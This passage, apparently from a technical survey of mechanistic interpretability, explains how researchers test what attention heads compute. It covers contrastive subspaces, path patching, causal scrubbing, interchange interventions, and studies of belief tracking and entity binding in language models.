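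Lee and colleagues first tried the method on single attention heads that they trained on a retrieval task. Each head receives 16 vectors, each with a label and two hidden variables, and a selector vector that contains the two variables of one of these vectors in a different encoding. The head has to attend to the matching vector and output its label. The researchers varied the number of independent entries in each variable from 2 to 6 for heads with 8 dimensions and from 4 to 12 for heads with 16.

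The method recovered the correct rank of both variables when the head had enough dimensions for both. When it didn't, the head stored them in superposition, meaning that they shared dimensions, and the recovered ranks were wrong. Most heads still solved the task with 99% accuracy, so high accuracy doesn't show that a head keeps the variables separate. Lee and colleagues suspect that the softmax makes this sharing possible, since the right key only needs to score higher than the others. When there were enough dimensions, the heads often treated the entries of one variable as several independent features, so the variables a researcher defines may not match the head's features one to one.

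To check that the subspaces matter, Lee and colleagues exchanged part of the keys. Let V have the right singular vectors as its columns, and let k_1 be the key to which the head should attend and k_2 a random other one. The new keys are

```
k_1' = k_1 + V V^T (k_2 - k_1)
k_2' = k_2 + V V^T (k_1 - k_2)
```

so the keys trade their components in the subspace and keep the rest. Exchanging both variables moved all of the head's attention to the other position. Random subspaces with the same number of dimensions had a much smaller effect. This control loses its value as the subspace approaches the size of the whole head, because exchanging almost any subspace that large amounts to exchanging the entire keys.

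### Categories and boxes in language models

In Llama 3.1 8B, Lee and colleagues studied filter heads, which attend to the items in a list that belong to a requested category. Using 2,000 prompts, they selected the three heads that attended most selectively to those items. The matching keys were the items in the requested category, and the mismatching keys were all the others. ΔC had rank 1 for each of five categories, including fruits, animals and vehicles.

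Swapping components in the five-dimensional subspace that these directions span moved attention, for example from a fruit to an animal, far more than swaps in random subspaces of the same size did. But some of the attention stayed where it was, so these heads must also use something outside this subspace.

Another experiment examined how a model tracks which things belong together. The prompts describe nine objects in nine boxes and end with a question, such as which box the jam is in. A model can find the answer by order, if it stores that the jam came second and looks for the second box. It can also look for the box linked to the word "jam", which Lee and colleagues call the lexical mechanism.

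The two mechanisms normally lead to the same box, so each needs its own contrast. For order, Lee and colleagues always asked about the same object but shuffled the list, and compared the box in the matching place with the others. For the word, they made a copy of each prompt that asked about a different object, and compared the boxes of the two objects. The first contrast doesn't fully isolate order, because the box in the matching place is always the queried object's box too. However, they tested the resulting subspace on objects they hadn't asked about when constructing it, and a direction specific to one object would help little there.

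In the nine heads that attended to the correct box at least 30% of the time, order usually took up 2 or 3 dimensions and the word took up 9 or 10. Exchanging either component moved some of the attention to another box, exchanging both moved most of it, and exchanging random subspaces had a negligible effect. These heads thus combine two mechanisms that one cannot tell apart from an attention pattern. Lee and colleagues also ran the category and box interventions on Alibaba's Qwen 3 4B.

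The subspaces can also be used to break down individual scores. Lee and colleagues split each query into a part for order, a part for the word and a remainder, and multiplied each part by the keys. In one of the heads, the word contributed more than order did, though this may only be because it has more dimensions. The order part also added to the score of one wrong box, and the word part to the score of another. Such errors are easy to miss after the softmax. A considerable part of the scores came from the remainder, which plays the same role as the error terms in QK attribution. If the two subspaces overlap, each one's share of the score also depends on which is removed first.

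QK attribution can find interactions that nobody expected, such as sound matching. Contrastive covariance requires a hypothesis, but it doesn't depend on a dictionary containing the right feature.

### From single prompts to general rules

A feature pair that seems to explain a head's attention on one prompt may not predict its attention on another. One head that Luger and colleagues studied links the two tokens into which the model splits a year, such as "1" and "776". QK attribution paired a key feature for the token "1" with a query feature for the specific three digits that followed, which suggested that the head linked the tokens for all years from 1000 to 1999. When the researchers inserted one year after another into a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986, a limit that neither the attributions nor the attention patterns had indicated.

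One response is to calculate the interactions between all features from the weights. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) computes the score that each feature, as a query, would give to every other feature as a key, and applies a softmax to these scores. It then picks out query features that give most of their simulated attention to a few keys, and key features that receive much attention from the queries that attend to them most. This covers every pair without any prompts, but it includes pairs that never occur together in a text, and a large interaction between two such features has no effect on the model's behaviour.

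Bilinear sparse dictionaries address this problem by learning from real attention patterns. Researchers train one dictionary for queries and another for keys to reproduce the model's attention pattern, not its activations. They multiply the interaction of each feature pair by a number in a mask, and a penalty pushes these numbers towards zero. A pair remains only if the reproduced pattern gets noticeably worse without it. Because the training target is the pattern after the softmax, the dictionaries need not represent differences between scores that are too low to matter. The remaining pairs form a shortlist for the whole layer, but people still have to interpret the features, and some pairs may have no simple description.

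A rule for a head's behaviour must also include what the head writes. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) therefore uses features to describe both a head's inputs and its output. An output feature becomes active if the head attends to a token whose features are turned into that output by the head's value matrix. In the "Aunt Sally" case, such a rule might be "after a title, attend to a name that had the same title, and predict that name".

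The softmax makes such rules harder to state. If a head scores one kind of key at 8 and another at 4, it attends to the second kind only when the first is absent, so the rule for the second kind has to include that condition. Luger and colleagues note that they examined only one query and one key at a time and would miss any logic based on competition among keys.

### From the feature back to its writer

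A feature in a key may have little to do with the token at that position. Luger and colleagues found a head that attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh". The strongest feature pair was a query feature for Ivory Coast and a key feature for Zambia.

The text was about a trip to Zambia, and the head seemed to respond to countries that didn't fit. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the attention to "a" from 0.87 to 0.08. With Lusaka, the Zambian capital, it was 0.10. The median for the 51 other African countries was 0.27, higher than for Zambia but well below the original value, so the mismatch between countries is only part of the explanation.

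The word "a" can't have supplied a feature for Zambia by itself. The only earlier token related to the country was "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit. Luger and colleagues therefore looked for heads that attend from "a" to this name, and found one whose OV matrix writes the Zambian features that the later head reads in its keys.

This search identifies the earlier head that wrote the features, which QK attribution does not do, and the two heads are another case of K-composition. A direct test of the link would remove the Zambian features from the earlier head's output, only where it enters the later head's keys, and measure whether attention from "Ivory" to "a" falls.

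## What shows that one step happens before another?

Suppose someone ran the test on "Ivory Coast", and removing the Zambian features from the later head's keys made its attention to "a" collapse. This would show that the later head depends on the earlier one. Two computations are successive steps of an algorithm only if they are linked in this way, but "order" can mean four different things:

- layer depth, where one component sits in an earlier layer than another;
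- decodability, where a probe recovers one variable at an earlier layer than another;
- training order, where one component forms earlier in training than another;
- causal dependence, where changing the result of one step changes what another step does.

Within one run of a model, information moves only from lower layers to higher ones, so a head in layer 7 can't affect a head in layer 5, and two heads in the same layer can't affect each other. Layer order can therefore rule out a proposed sequence of steps, but it can't establish one, since the later head may not use anything the earlier head wrote. When a model generates text, it starts again at the first layer for each new token, so the result of its last layer can influence early layers at the next position, but only through the token it has just produced.

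The layer at which a probe first recovers a variable is also weak evidence of the order of steps. In the base-digit study, the power, the quotient and the answer became decodable in the order of the formula, but the output positions took neither the power nor the quotient from the token where the probes found them. If a layer stores a variable in a nonlinear form, an MLP can also use it before any linear probe detects it.

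### Heads can form in the opposite order

The order in which a model's parts form during training can differ from the order in which they act when the model runs. An induction head needs a previous-token head in an earlier layer, so the previous-token head acts first in the finished model. But *Birth of a Transformer* found that it formed last in a simplified two-layer model, in which several matrices stayed frozen at random values. Training formed the induction head's output matrix first, then the matrix that forms its keys, then the previous-token head. The output matrix can start early because a head that still attends evenly to all tokens picks up a little of the right one along with the others.

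In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer attention-only transformers on short sequences of images and labels. The last image belonged to the same class as an earlier one, and the model had to repeat the earlier image's label. During training, the researchers clamped parts of the induction circuit, holding certain activations at the values a finished circuit would produce. They found that three parts learned smoothly on their own but slowed one another's learning: the first-layer heads that copy the previous token, the matching of queries with keys, and the copying of the label to the output.

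A toy model explains the delay. Suppose the circuit's output is the product of three numbers, a, b and c, which should equal 1:

```
loss           = (1 - abc)^2 / 2
gradient for a = -(1 - abc) · bc
```

While a is small, it grows about a hundred times more slowly if b and c are both 0.1 than if both are 1. All three therefore change little for a long time and then grow together. In the transformers, the data determined which part caused the longest delay. More image classes slowed the matching, and more labels slowed the copying.

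The timing even depends on settings that have nothing to do with the algorithm. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) could predict how many updates a model needs before induction heads appear from the batch size and context size. Model size made no significant difference. For batches of 16 texts with 1,024 tokens each, their formula gives about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens.

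Researchers can also track the link between two heads during training. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) mentions earlier work that did this for the K-composition between previous-token heads and induction heads. This bears more directly on whether one head depends on the other, but it only shows when the link forms, and a separate test is needed to show whether the trained model relies on it.

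### Testing a chain from writer to answer

Suppose the claim is that a writer's output enters a reader's query, that this determines where the reader attends, and that the answer depends on it. A researcher can test the chain in four steps:

1. Replace the writer's output with its output on a donor prompt, but only where it enters the reader's query. (For K-composition, do the same with the key.)
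2. Check that the reader's attention moves to the position that the claim predicts for this donor, and that the answer changes to match.
3. Replace the writer's output everywhere, but keep the reader's attention weights from the original prompt. Check that most of the effect disappears.
4. Repeat the patches for the reverse and parallel alternatives.

The third step uses a wider patch than the first because a query affects only the attention weights. If the researcher changed only the query, restoring the weights would cancel the whole effect in any model, so the test would be a useful check on the code but wouldn't show how this model works.

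With the wider patch, the result could have gone either way. For example, say the correct answer leads by 4 logits. Replacing the writer's output everywhere reduces the lead to 1, and restoring the reader's attention brings it back to 3.5. Most of the effect then depends on where this reader attends, while the remaining loss of 0.5 comes from other routes. (The split is approximate, since routes can interact.)

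Singh and colleagues used a related test to check whether the first-layer heads contribute to the answer directly, rather than through the second layer. They removed these heads' outputs but kept the second layer's attention patterns and values from the intact run. Accuracy fell by only 0.01 percentage points, to 99.98%. In the trained model, these heads therefore affect accuracy almost entirely through the second layer. Earlier in training, the same intervention increased the loss, so their direct contribution mattered then.

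Another possibility is that several components write the same information in parallel. Singh and colleagues found three previous-token heads, each of which could by itself support at least one of the strongest induction heads. A researcher has to patch the candidate components together as well as separately to detect this.

Patching in the reverse direction tests the order only if the patch could succeed. If the writer is in an earlier layer than the reader, the patch must fail, because the reader can't affect the writer in the same run. But a model may have several heads for each job. If heads in layers 3 and 7 track the character count and heads in layers 5 and 9 track the line width, the count could feed into the computation of the width, or the width into that of the count, so the reverse patch could succeed.

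### Path patching

Restricting a change to one route between two heads takes some work, because everything a head writes goes into the shared residual stream. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced path patching for this purpose, using it to analyse the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. The source was a sentence from this task, and the donor was a sentence with the same structure but three unrelated names, so that no name occurred twice.

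To test whether inhibition head 8.6 affects the query of name mover 9.9, for instance, one proceeds as follows:

1. Run the model on the source and on the donor, and store the output of every head.
2. Run it on the source again. Hold every head at its source output except 8.6, which gets its donor output. Recompute the MLPs and layer normalisations.
3. Record the query that 9.9 would compute in this run.
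4. Run the model on the source once more, insert the recorded query into 9.9, and let everything after it respond normally.

The drop in the correct name's lead measures how important the route is. Holding the other heads fixed excludes any route on which 8.6 affects 9.9 through a third head. Routes through MLPs remain open, so a "direct" effect here means one that passes through no other attention head. Wang and colleagues averaged each effect over more than 200 pairs of prompts.

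"Interpretability in the Wild" worked backwards from the model's answer. It first patched the paths from each head to the logits, which identified the name movers. It then patched the paths to the name movers' queries, which identified the four inhibition heads. Patching all four at once made the name movers attend less to the correct name and more to the first mention of the repeated one.

A donor with unrelated names mostly removes information. Wang and colleagues also used donors with contrary information, which allow a more specific prediction. Here they replaced the inhibition heads' entire outputs, not just one route. The correct name normally led by 3.55 logits. When the donor indicated the opposite position for the repeated name, the wrong name led by 0.99. When it also indicated the opposite name, the wrong name led by 3.16, nearly the reverse of the original result. Damage alone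 would be unlikely to produce such a strong preference for one wrong name.

Path patching can also show whether an earlier head affects a later head's attention through its queries or its keys. Other researchers had reported an induction mechanism in GPT-2 that works through the query, so Wang and colleagues patched the paths into the induction heads' keys and queries separately. Two previous-token heads, 2.2 and 4.11, had a clear effect through the keys, while no head had a significant effect through the queries. The evidence on this task therefore favours K-composition.

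Finding the parallel routes was harder. Removing all three name movers reduced the correct name's lead by only 5%, because other heads compensated. Some of these backup heads had contributed little before the removal. A small loss after an ablation therefore doesn't show that the removed step is unused in the intact model, or that the backup was already part of the normal sequence.

*Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) reports that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues later generalised path patching to any number of paths. It also describes attribution patching, which estimates the effects of many patches from two forward passes and one backward pass. This is much faster than running each patch, but it shares the weakness of other gradient-based methods, so anyone using its estimates as evidence of order should confirm the important links with actual patches.

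### Climbing a tree, one layer at a time

The indirect-object circuit has only a few steps, and most of them do different things. *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer* (Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues, 2024) studies a model that seems to repeat the same step in successive layers. The model receives the edges of a 16-node tree in shuffled order, followed by a goal and the root, and has to output the path from the root to the goal. It has six layers with one attention head each. After training on 150,000 trees, it found the complete path in 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

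The path from root to goal is easier to find backwards because each node has only one parent. Suppose the tree contains the edges 3→7 and 7→12, the root is 3 and the goal is 12. The head in layer 1 copies each edge's source onto its target, so that the token for 7 also carries 3 and the token for 12 also carries 7. It also copies the goal, 12, to the final position. The head in layer 2 finds the edge that ends in 12 and retrieves 7, and the head in layer 3 finds the edge that ends in 7 and retrieves 3. Since 3 is the root, the next node on the path is 7. Brinkmann and colleagues call these heads deduction heads. With six layers, the model can move up at most five edges.

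They attribute the deduction heads to K-composition, but by the definitions used here, their description fits Q- and V-composition better. The head computes its query at the final position, where layer 1 has put the goal, and it can match this goal directly with the edge's target token. It then reads the source node, which layer 1 attached to the target, through the values. The matrix they examine for layer 2 is consistent with this, since it pairs the first head's output on the query side with plain token embeddings on the key side. Someone who relied on the K-composition label and patched only the keys might wrongly conclude that the two heads aren't linked.

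Brinkmann and colleagues tested their account with causal scrubbing. This method replaces an activation with one from another input on which, according to the hypothesis, it should mean the same thing. Here the hypothesis is that the head in layer l writes the node l - 1 edges above the goal. The researchers therefore took two trees that shared this node but differed elsewhere, and replaced the head's output on one tree with its output on the other. If only the node matters, the model should perform as well as before. The score is the share of performance that survives:

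```
recovered = (L_scrubbed - L_random) / (L_model - L_random)
```

L is the loss, and L_random is the loss of a model that assigns every token the same probability. If the intact model has a loss of 0.1, the random model 2.7 and the scrubbed model 0.23, the score is 95%.

For paths of up to five edges, scrubbing preserved close to 100% of the performance. For longer paths, the hypothesis still explained most of what the first four heads do, but not what the last two do. Scrubbing those two made the model confidently wrong. They are in the right layers to continue the climb, but they also serve as a fallback that favours children of the current node that have children of their own, and on long paths they do not continue the climb.

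The scrubbing results are strong evidence about what each head writes, but less direct evidence that each head depends on the one below it, because the replacement output always contains the same node as the original. A direct test would take a head's output from a tree with a different node at that level, insert it only into the next head's query, and check whether the next head's attention moves to the edge above the new node.

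The weights could have provided some of this evidence, but because of the MLPs, Brinkmann and colleagues traced the link only from layer 1 to layer 2, and had to include a term for the MLP in between. They regard the scrubbing results as evidence that each later head continues the climb from the previous head's output.

The model also climbs in parallel from other nodes of the tree, storing the resulting pieces of path at certain tokens whose own content is no longer needed. Brinkmann and colleagues call these tokens register tokens. Some of them come before the goal in the prompt. Since the model can't attend to later tokens, the pieces stored there can't depend on the goal, whichever layer computes them. The last layers can then join the pieces to the path that starts from the goal.

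To find out when this route matters, the researchers replaced the register tokens' activations after layer 4 with those from another tree. This had no effect on paths of up to four edges, a minimal effect at five, and a significant effect beyond that. The answer for short paths therefore probably comes from the climb rather than the stored pieces, but "one step per layer" describes only part of the procedure for long paths.

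### A circuit with two branches

Even a well-supported list of steps may not form a single sequence. Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2025), in *An explainable transformer circuit for compositional generalization*, trained a small transformer to apply a rule from an example to new symbols. Its encoder processes the prompt and its decoder writes the answer, and each has two layers of eight heads. The model reached 98% accuracy on 2,000 new problems.

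In one such problem, the question is "B S A", the colours are A = red, B = blue and D = pink, and the example is "A S D = pink red". The example shows that S swaps the two colours, so the answer is "red blue". For this problem, the pseudocode that Tang and colleagues give amounts to the following, counting places from 1:

```
question = [B, S, A]
colour   = {A: red, B: blue, D: pink}
example  = [A, S, D] -> [pink, red]
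places   = [3, 1]          # pink belongs to D, red to A
for p in places:
    output colour[question[p]]
```

The transformer does this by marking tokens with places and then matching the marks. These are its steps for the first output, "red":

| Step | Head | What it does | Uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | encoder 0.5 | "A" in "A = red" attends to "A" in the question and receives its place, third | – |
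| 2 | encoder 1.1 | "red" attends to this "A" and receives "third" | step 1 |
| 3 | encoder 1.0 and 1.2 | "pink" in the example attends to "D" and "S", whose positions together indicate that D is third | – |
| 4 | decoder 0.6 | the start token attends to "pink" and receives "third" | step 3 |
| 5 | decoder 1.5 | the start token attends to the colour marked "third" and copies "red" | steps 2 and 4 |

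Steps 1 and 2 prepare the output head's keys, while steps 3 and 4 prepare its query. Neither branch depends on the other's result, and the heads of steps 2 and 3 run in the same layer, so the numbering is partly a convention. The evidence can support the claim that step 2 follows step 1, step 4 follows step 3, and step 5 depends on both branches.

Tang and colleagues traced the key branch by freezing the output head's queries, averaging out every encoder head but one, and measuring how often the output head still attended to the correct colour. To test longer chains, they extended path patching so that each link carries only the effect of one head on the next. Ablating step 1 and a head that does similar work removed the information about places from the output of step 2. Ablating step 2 and a similar head disrupted this information in the output head's keys. These effects are more direct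 evidence for the order within the branch than the heads' positions in the network.

For the query branch, keeping one encoder head at a time was not enough, because one head supplies the position of "D" and another supplies the position of "S". Keeping a single head misses cases like this, where several heads are needed together. The researchers instead removed one head at a time and kept the rest, though this misses cases where another head can replace the removed one.

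The most specific test swapped the positions of A and B in the values that head 0.5 reads, again with the output head's queries frozen. If the account is correct, this swap should make "blue" carry the mark "third", and the output head should attend to "blue" instead of "red", which it did.

However, the swap did not completely change the tokens that the model produced. Tang and colleagues attribute this to other heads that do similar work. The experiment confirms the chain as far as the output head's attention, but only partly confirms the last link, from this attention to the answer.

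### Does the same behaviour need a second layer?

GPT-2 small solves the indirect-object task through several layers of heads, but the task may not require them. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* reduces it to six tokens: a start marker, two names, a repetition of one of them, another marker and the answer. After "John Mary John", for example, the answer is "Mary". A one-layer model with one head gave each name a probability of about 0.5, while a one-layer model with two heads reached perfect accuracy.

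The two heads can't use each other's output, so they can't be successive steps. Instead, the model adds their results. If c is the direction of the correct name and i that of the incorrect one, the outputs are approximately

```
head 1:  c + i
head 2:  c - i
sum:     2c
```

The model doesn't need a separate step to detect the repetition because the repeated name is always in the same position, just before the second marker. One head can collect both names while the other mainly uses that position to suppress the wrong one. A model trained without positional information reached only about 70% accuracy. Because the training data contained all 60 possible sequences, the perfect score does not measure how well the solution would work on new names or longer sentences.

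On the same task, a model with two layers and one head per layer did learn to compose. Removing the first layer's output from the second head's queries reduced accuracy by about 100%, removing it from the values reduced accuracy by about 93%, and removing it from the keys reduced accuracy by about 27%. The abstract says that the model composes primarily through query-key interactions, but these figures suggest that it composes mainly through queries and values. The figures come from subtracting the first layer's output. Replacing it with the output from a prompt that repeats the other name would better test what passes between the layers.

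This model could also have run its two heads in parallel, with the second ignoring the first. The sequential and parallel versions give the same answers, so the answers don't show whether one step happens before another. Having a second layer doesn't show this either, because only the ablations distinguish a two-layer model that composes its heads from one that doesn't.

Some tasks are harder to solve in parallel. Aoyama and colleagues note earlier work showing that induction needs at least two attention layers unless the hidden dimension is exponentially larger. In an experiment in *Birth of a Transformer* where the first token of each repeated pair came from a fixed set, a two-layer model predicted over 99% of the repeated pairs correctly, while a one-layer model predicted around 55%. If a small two-layer model succeeds at such a task, its second layer very probably uses the output of its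 first, but patching is still needed to find out which heads are involved and whether they are connected through queries, keys or values.

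## What shows which procedure the heads carry out?

Patching can show which heads a model uses and how they are connected, but still leave open which rule they follow. In the indirect-object task, the inhibition heads could make the name movers avoid the word "John", or avoid whichever name came first. Both rules use the same heads in the same order, and both give "Mary" when "John" comes first.

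A well-chosen input can distinguish some procedures. For example, a line of very long words can show whether the heads count characters or tokens. But two procedures can give the same output for every input and differ only in what they compute along the way. To tell those apart, a researcher has to change an intermediate result.

### Swapping one variable between two inputs

Causal abstraction is a formal account of when a network carries out an algorithm. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) starts from a candidate algorithm written as a causal model, a set of variables with a rule for computing each one from others. The researcher assigns each variable to some part of the network. The network implements the algorithm if changing a variable in the algorithm always has the same result as making the matching change in the network.

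The most common such change is an interchange intervention, which gives a variable the value it would have on a donor input. In the network, this is ordinary patching. Making the same change in the algorithm gives a predicted output for each pair of source and donor. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of pairs on which the network's output matches this prediction.

A task from animal psychology makes a small example. It presents two pairs of objects, and the answer is yes (1) if both pairs match or neither does, and no (0) otherwise. Let each object be 0 or 1, and let [x = y] be 1 if x equals y and 0 if not. Here are two candidates, adapted from circuits that Geiger and colleagues discuss:

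```
Candidate 1                   Candidate 2
first  = [a1 = a2]            first  = [a1 = a2]
second = [a3 = a4]            result = [[a1 = a2] = [a3 = a4]]
answer = [first = second]     answer = result
```

They give the same answer on all 16 inputs, and a probe would find `first` in both. But Candidate 2 computes `first` without using it. Take the source 1, 1, 0, 1, where only the first pair matches, and the donor 0, 1, 0, 0, where only the second does. The answer to each is 0. Now put the donor's value of `first` into the source:

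```
Candidate 1:  first = 0, second = 0, answer = [0 = 0] = 1
Candidate 2:  first = 0, result = 0, answer = 0
```

Candidate 1 predicts an answer that neither input produces on its own. If a network gives that answer, the patch can't simply have carried over the donor's answer.

The test requires knowing which activations hold `first`. Geiger and colleagues describe a hand-built network in which two neurons compute max(0, a1 - a2) and max(0, a2 - a1). Both neurons output 0 exactly when the first pair matches, so together they hold `first`. They output 0 and 0 on the source, and 0 and 1 on the donor. Copying the donor's values into the source run changes the network's answer to 1, as Candidate 1 predicts.

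The tree-climbing study used causal scrubbing, in which a correct hypothesis predicts no change. An interchange intervention is a more demanding test because the hypothesis has to predict a particular new answer.

### Tracking what characters believe

In *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) applied this method to large language models. They wrote simple stories in which two characters each fill a container. For example, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The model has to say what one character believes a container holds. Neither character can see what the other does, so when the question is about Bob, the right answer is "beer" for the bottle and "unknown" for the cup.

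Most of the experiments used Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which answered about 95% of these questions correctly. Each experiment used 80 samples that the model got right.

Their candidate algorithm relies on ordering IDs, which are marks that record whether a character, an object or a drink is the first or second of its kind in the story. An ordering ID doesn't depend on the word, so "Bob" and "Carla" would exchange IDs if the sentences changed places. The algorithm uses these marks in two retrievals, which Prakash and colleagues call lookbacks. For the question about Bob and the bottle, they work like this:

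```
stored at "beer":     character 1, object 1, drink 1
stored at "coffee":   character 2, object 2, drink 2
question:             character 1, object 1

binding lookback:     (character 1, object 1) matches "beer"
                      -> retrieve "drink 1"
answer lookback:      "drink 1" matches "beer"
                      -> retrieve the word "beer"
```

Every lookback has three parts. The pointer is at the token where the information is needed, here the last token of the prompt, and enters the query. The address is at the token that holds the information and enters the key. The payload is stored next to the address and travels through the value. In the binding lookback, the payload is "drink 1", which becomes the pointer of the answer lookback.

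The pointer and the address are copies of the same earlier mark. Matching them therefore depends on the term of the attention score in which earlier components supply both the query and the key. Prakash and colleagues contrast this with the standard induction head, where only the key relies on such a copy.

### Where in the model each step takes place

The most informative experiment concerns the answer lookback. Suppose the source story is the one above and the question is about Carla and the cup, so the answer is "coffee". In the donor story, Carla and the cup come first, the drinks are new, and the answer is "tea". The researchers replaced the residual-stream vector at the last token of the source prompt with the donor's, one layer at a time.

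If the last token already holds the answer, the model should output "tea" after the swap. If it holds only the pointer "drink 1", the model should look up the first drink in the source story and output "beer", which is the answer to neither prompt. Swapping at any layer from 34 to 52 produced "beer", and swapping after layer 56 produced "tea". The model therefore seems to replace the pointer with the word between layers 52 and 56.

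Another experiment tested what the drink tokens store. The donor had the same two sentences in the opposite order. The researchers replaced the vectors at "beer" and "coffee" with the donor's vectors at the same words. The words stayed the same while their ordering IDs changed, and the answer switched to the other drink.

Prakash and colleagues also swapped the vectors at the characters and objects in the story, where the ordering IDs originate. This should change address and pointer alike, so they should still match and the answer should stay the same. If the drink tokens are frozen at their original values, however, only the pointer changes, and the model should choose the other drink. The results agreed with both predictions. These are the layers at which each swap had its predicted effect:

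| Information | Where the researchers swapped it | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering IDs of characters and objects | their tokens in the story, with the drinks frozen | 20–34 |
| Address and payload of the binding lookback | drink tokens | 33–38 |
| Pointer of the answer lookback | last token | 34–52 |
| Payload of the answer lookback | last token | after 56 |

The layer ranges follow the order of the algorithm. They are better evidence of that order than a sequence of probe scores because each range marks where a swap changes the answer in a particular way.

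Prakash and colleagues found signs of a third lookback in stories that say one character can observe the other. They used a donor in which the character can observe the other and a source in which she can't. Swapping only the sentence about who can see whom worked in layers 10 to 23, and swapping only the later question and answer tokens worked after layer 31. In between, neither swap worked alone, but swapping both did. We would expect this if the sentence holds an address and the later tokens hold a pointer, because changing only one of them would break the match. The researchers suspect that this lookback retrieves the ordering ID of the observed character.

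The same experiments gave similar results in Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct when the researchers swapped whole vectors. They also found preliminary evidence of the answer lookback on BigToM, a set of more varied stories. But the directions that carried the pointer in BigToM differed considerably from those in the restaurant stories, so a direction found on one set of texts can fail to identify the same step on another.

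### How much of this is evidence about heads?

These swaps replace everything the model has stored at a token rather than targeting an attention head, so they affect the queries, keys and values of all later heads as well as the MLPs.

They do allow an indirect argument that heads retrieve the answer. In the answer-lookback experiment, the vector at the last token came entirely from a story without beer. For the model to answer "beer", some head must have brought the word over after the swap. But the swap doesn't show that the pointer determined where this head attended. Heads could instead have brought over both drinks, and an MLP could then have kept the one that matched the pointer.

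Prakash and colleagues connected their results to particular heads through the weights. They first looked for the directions that carry the pointer. To do this, they collected activations at the last token, computed their singular vectors, and trained a mask that selected some of these vectors. Swaps restricted to the subspace that the selected vectors span also produced the predicted answers. The researchers then projected the query weights of every head onto the subspace and measured the size of the result:

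```
reading strength of a head = || normalised W_Q of the head × S ||
```

The columns of S are the selected singular vectors. Heads in later layers had the strongest query projections from the pointer's subspace. A similar calculation with value weights and the payload's subspace also pointed to later layers.

Like a composition score, this measures how well a head could read a direction, not whether it does so on these stories. The measure agrees with the layers of the answer lookback, so the highest-ranked heads are good candidates. A researcher could test them by using path patching to insert the donor's pointer into the queries of these heads alone and checking whether their attention moves from "coffee" to "beer".

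### Three ways to find the right word

The restaurant stories contain two characters, so a model can find the right drink by its place in the list. It's less clear whether models still do this in longer lists. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) compares three candidate mechanisms on lists of up to 20 groups.

Their source prompt might read "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?" In the donor, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. The researchers copy the vector at the last token from the donor to the source, just before the layer at which the model retrieves the answer. Each candidate predicts a different result:

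| Candidate | What the last token carries | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | the second group | jam |
| Lexical | the group that contains "Ann" | ale |
| Reflexive | a pointer to the word "pie" | pie |
| None of these | – | possibly still tea |

The reflexive mechanism solves a problem with word order. To answer "Who loves tea?" by the lexical mechanism, the model would have to find a "Tim" token that also carries information about "tea". In "Tim loves tea", "Tim" can't carry that information because it comes before "tea" and can't attend to it. But "tea" can store a pointer back to "Tim", which the model can retrieve when it processes the question.

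In Gemma-2 2B with 20 groups, the positional mechanism determined the answer almost alone when the last token pointed to the first or last group. For groups in the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of the answers. Many of the other answers came from groups near the one the last token pointed to, which suggests that the model records positions in the middle of a long list imprecisely. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms had more influence for these middle groups. The lexical mechanism mattered most when the answer was the last word of its group, and the reflexive mechanism when the answer was the first word, as the argument from word order implies. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found the same general pattern in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

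The swap in the example can't distinguish a pointer to "pie" from the answer "pie" itself. The researchers therefore used donors whose answer, such as "cod", doesn't occur in the source prompt. If the last token carried the answer, the model should output "cod", whereas a pointer would have nothing in the source to point to. The model did not output "cod" after a swap at the layer just before retrieval, but it did after a swap one layer later. The second result rules out the possibility that the model never outputs words missing from the prompt.

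The lexical mechanism needs only the question's word, but the reflexive mechanism needs information from the earlier copy of that word. When the answer came first in its group, blocking attention in layers 8 to 12 from the question's word to its earlier copy and the token after it cut accuracy to 6%. When the answer was in the middle, where the lexical mechanism can contribute, accuracy was still 90% after blocking attention from the question's word to all the words in the groups at every layer.

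To test how well the three mechanisms together explain the results, Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote the score of the answer in group i as a sum:

```
score(i) = w_pos · N(i; p, σ(p)²)     broad peak around group p
         + w_lex(l) · [i = l]         sharp peak at group l
         + w_ref(r) · [i = r]         sharp peak at group r
```

N is a normal distribution, and p, l and r are the groups selected by position, word and pointer. On a scale from 0 to 1, the predicted probabilities had an average similarity of 0.95 to those of Gemma-2 2B. A model in which position selects exactly one group scored 0.44, less than the 0.50 for giving every group the same probability. This comparison is harsh, because a model that predicts a single answer scores badly whenever Gemma spreads its probability. A model that used only position, with a broad peak, scored between 0.69 and 0.84, depending on where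 the answer stood in its group.

Each set of probabilities was an average over 150 swaps, so a good fit shows that the model uses all three mechanisms across many prompts, but not necessarily that it combines them on any single prompt. Lee and colleagues' work on objects in boxes helps address this gap, because they found separate subspaces for order and for the word within the same heads.

These results also limit what we can conclude from the belief-tracking study. A list of two has only a first and a last group, and position works best for those. Prakash and colleagues also tested stories with three characters in one model, but a model might well track beliefs differently in a story with fifteen.

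### Checking an answer without computing it

In the studies above, the researchers specified a candidate algorithm first and then found support for it or for a mixture. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, Kamath and colleagues expected one procedure and found evidence for another. Asked to reply yes or no to "The color of a banana is yellow?", the model answered "Yes", and it answered "No" when "yellow" was changed to "red".

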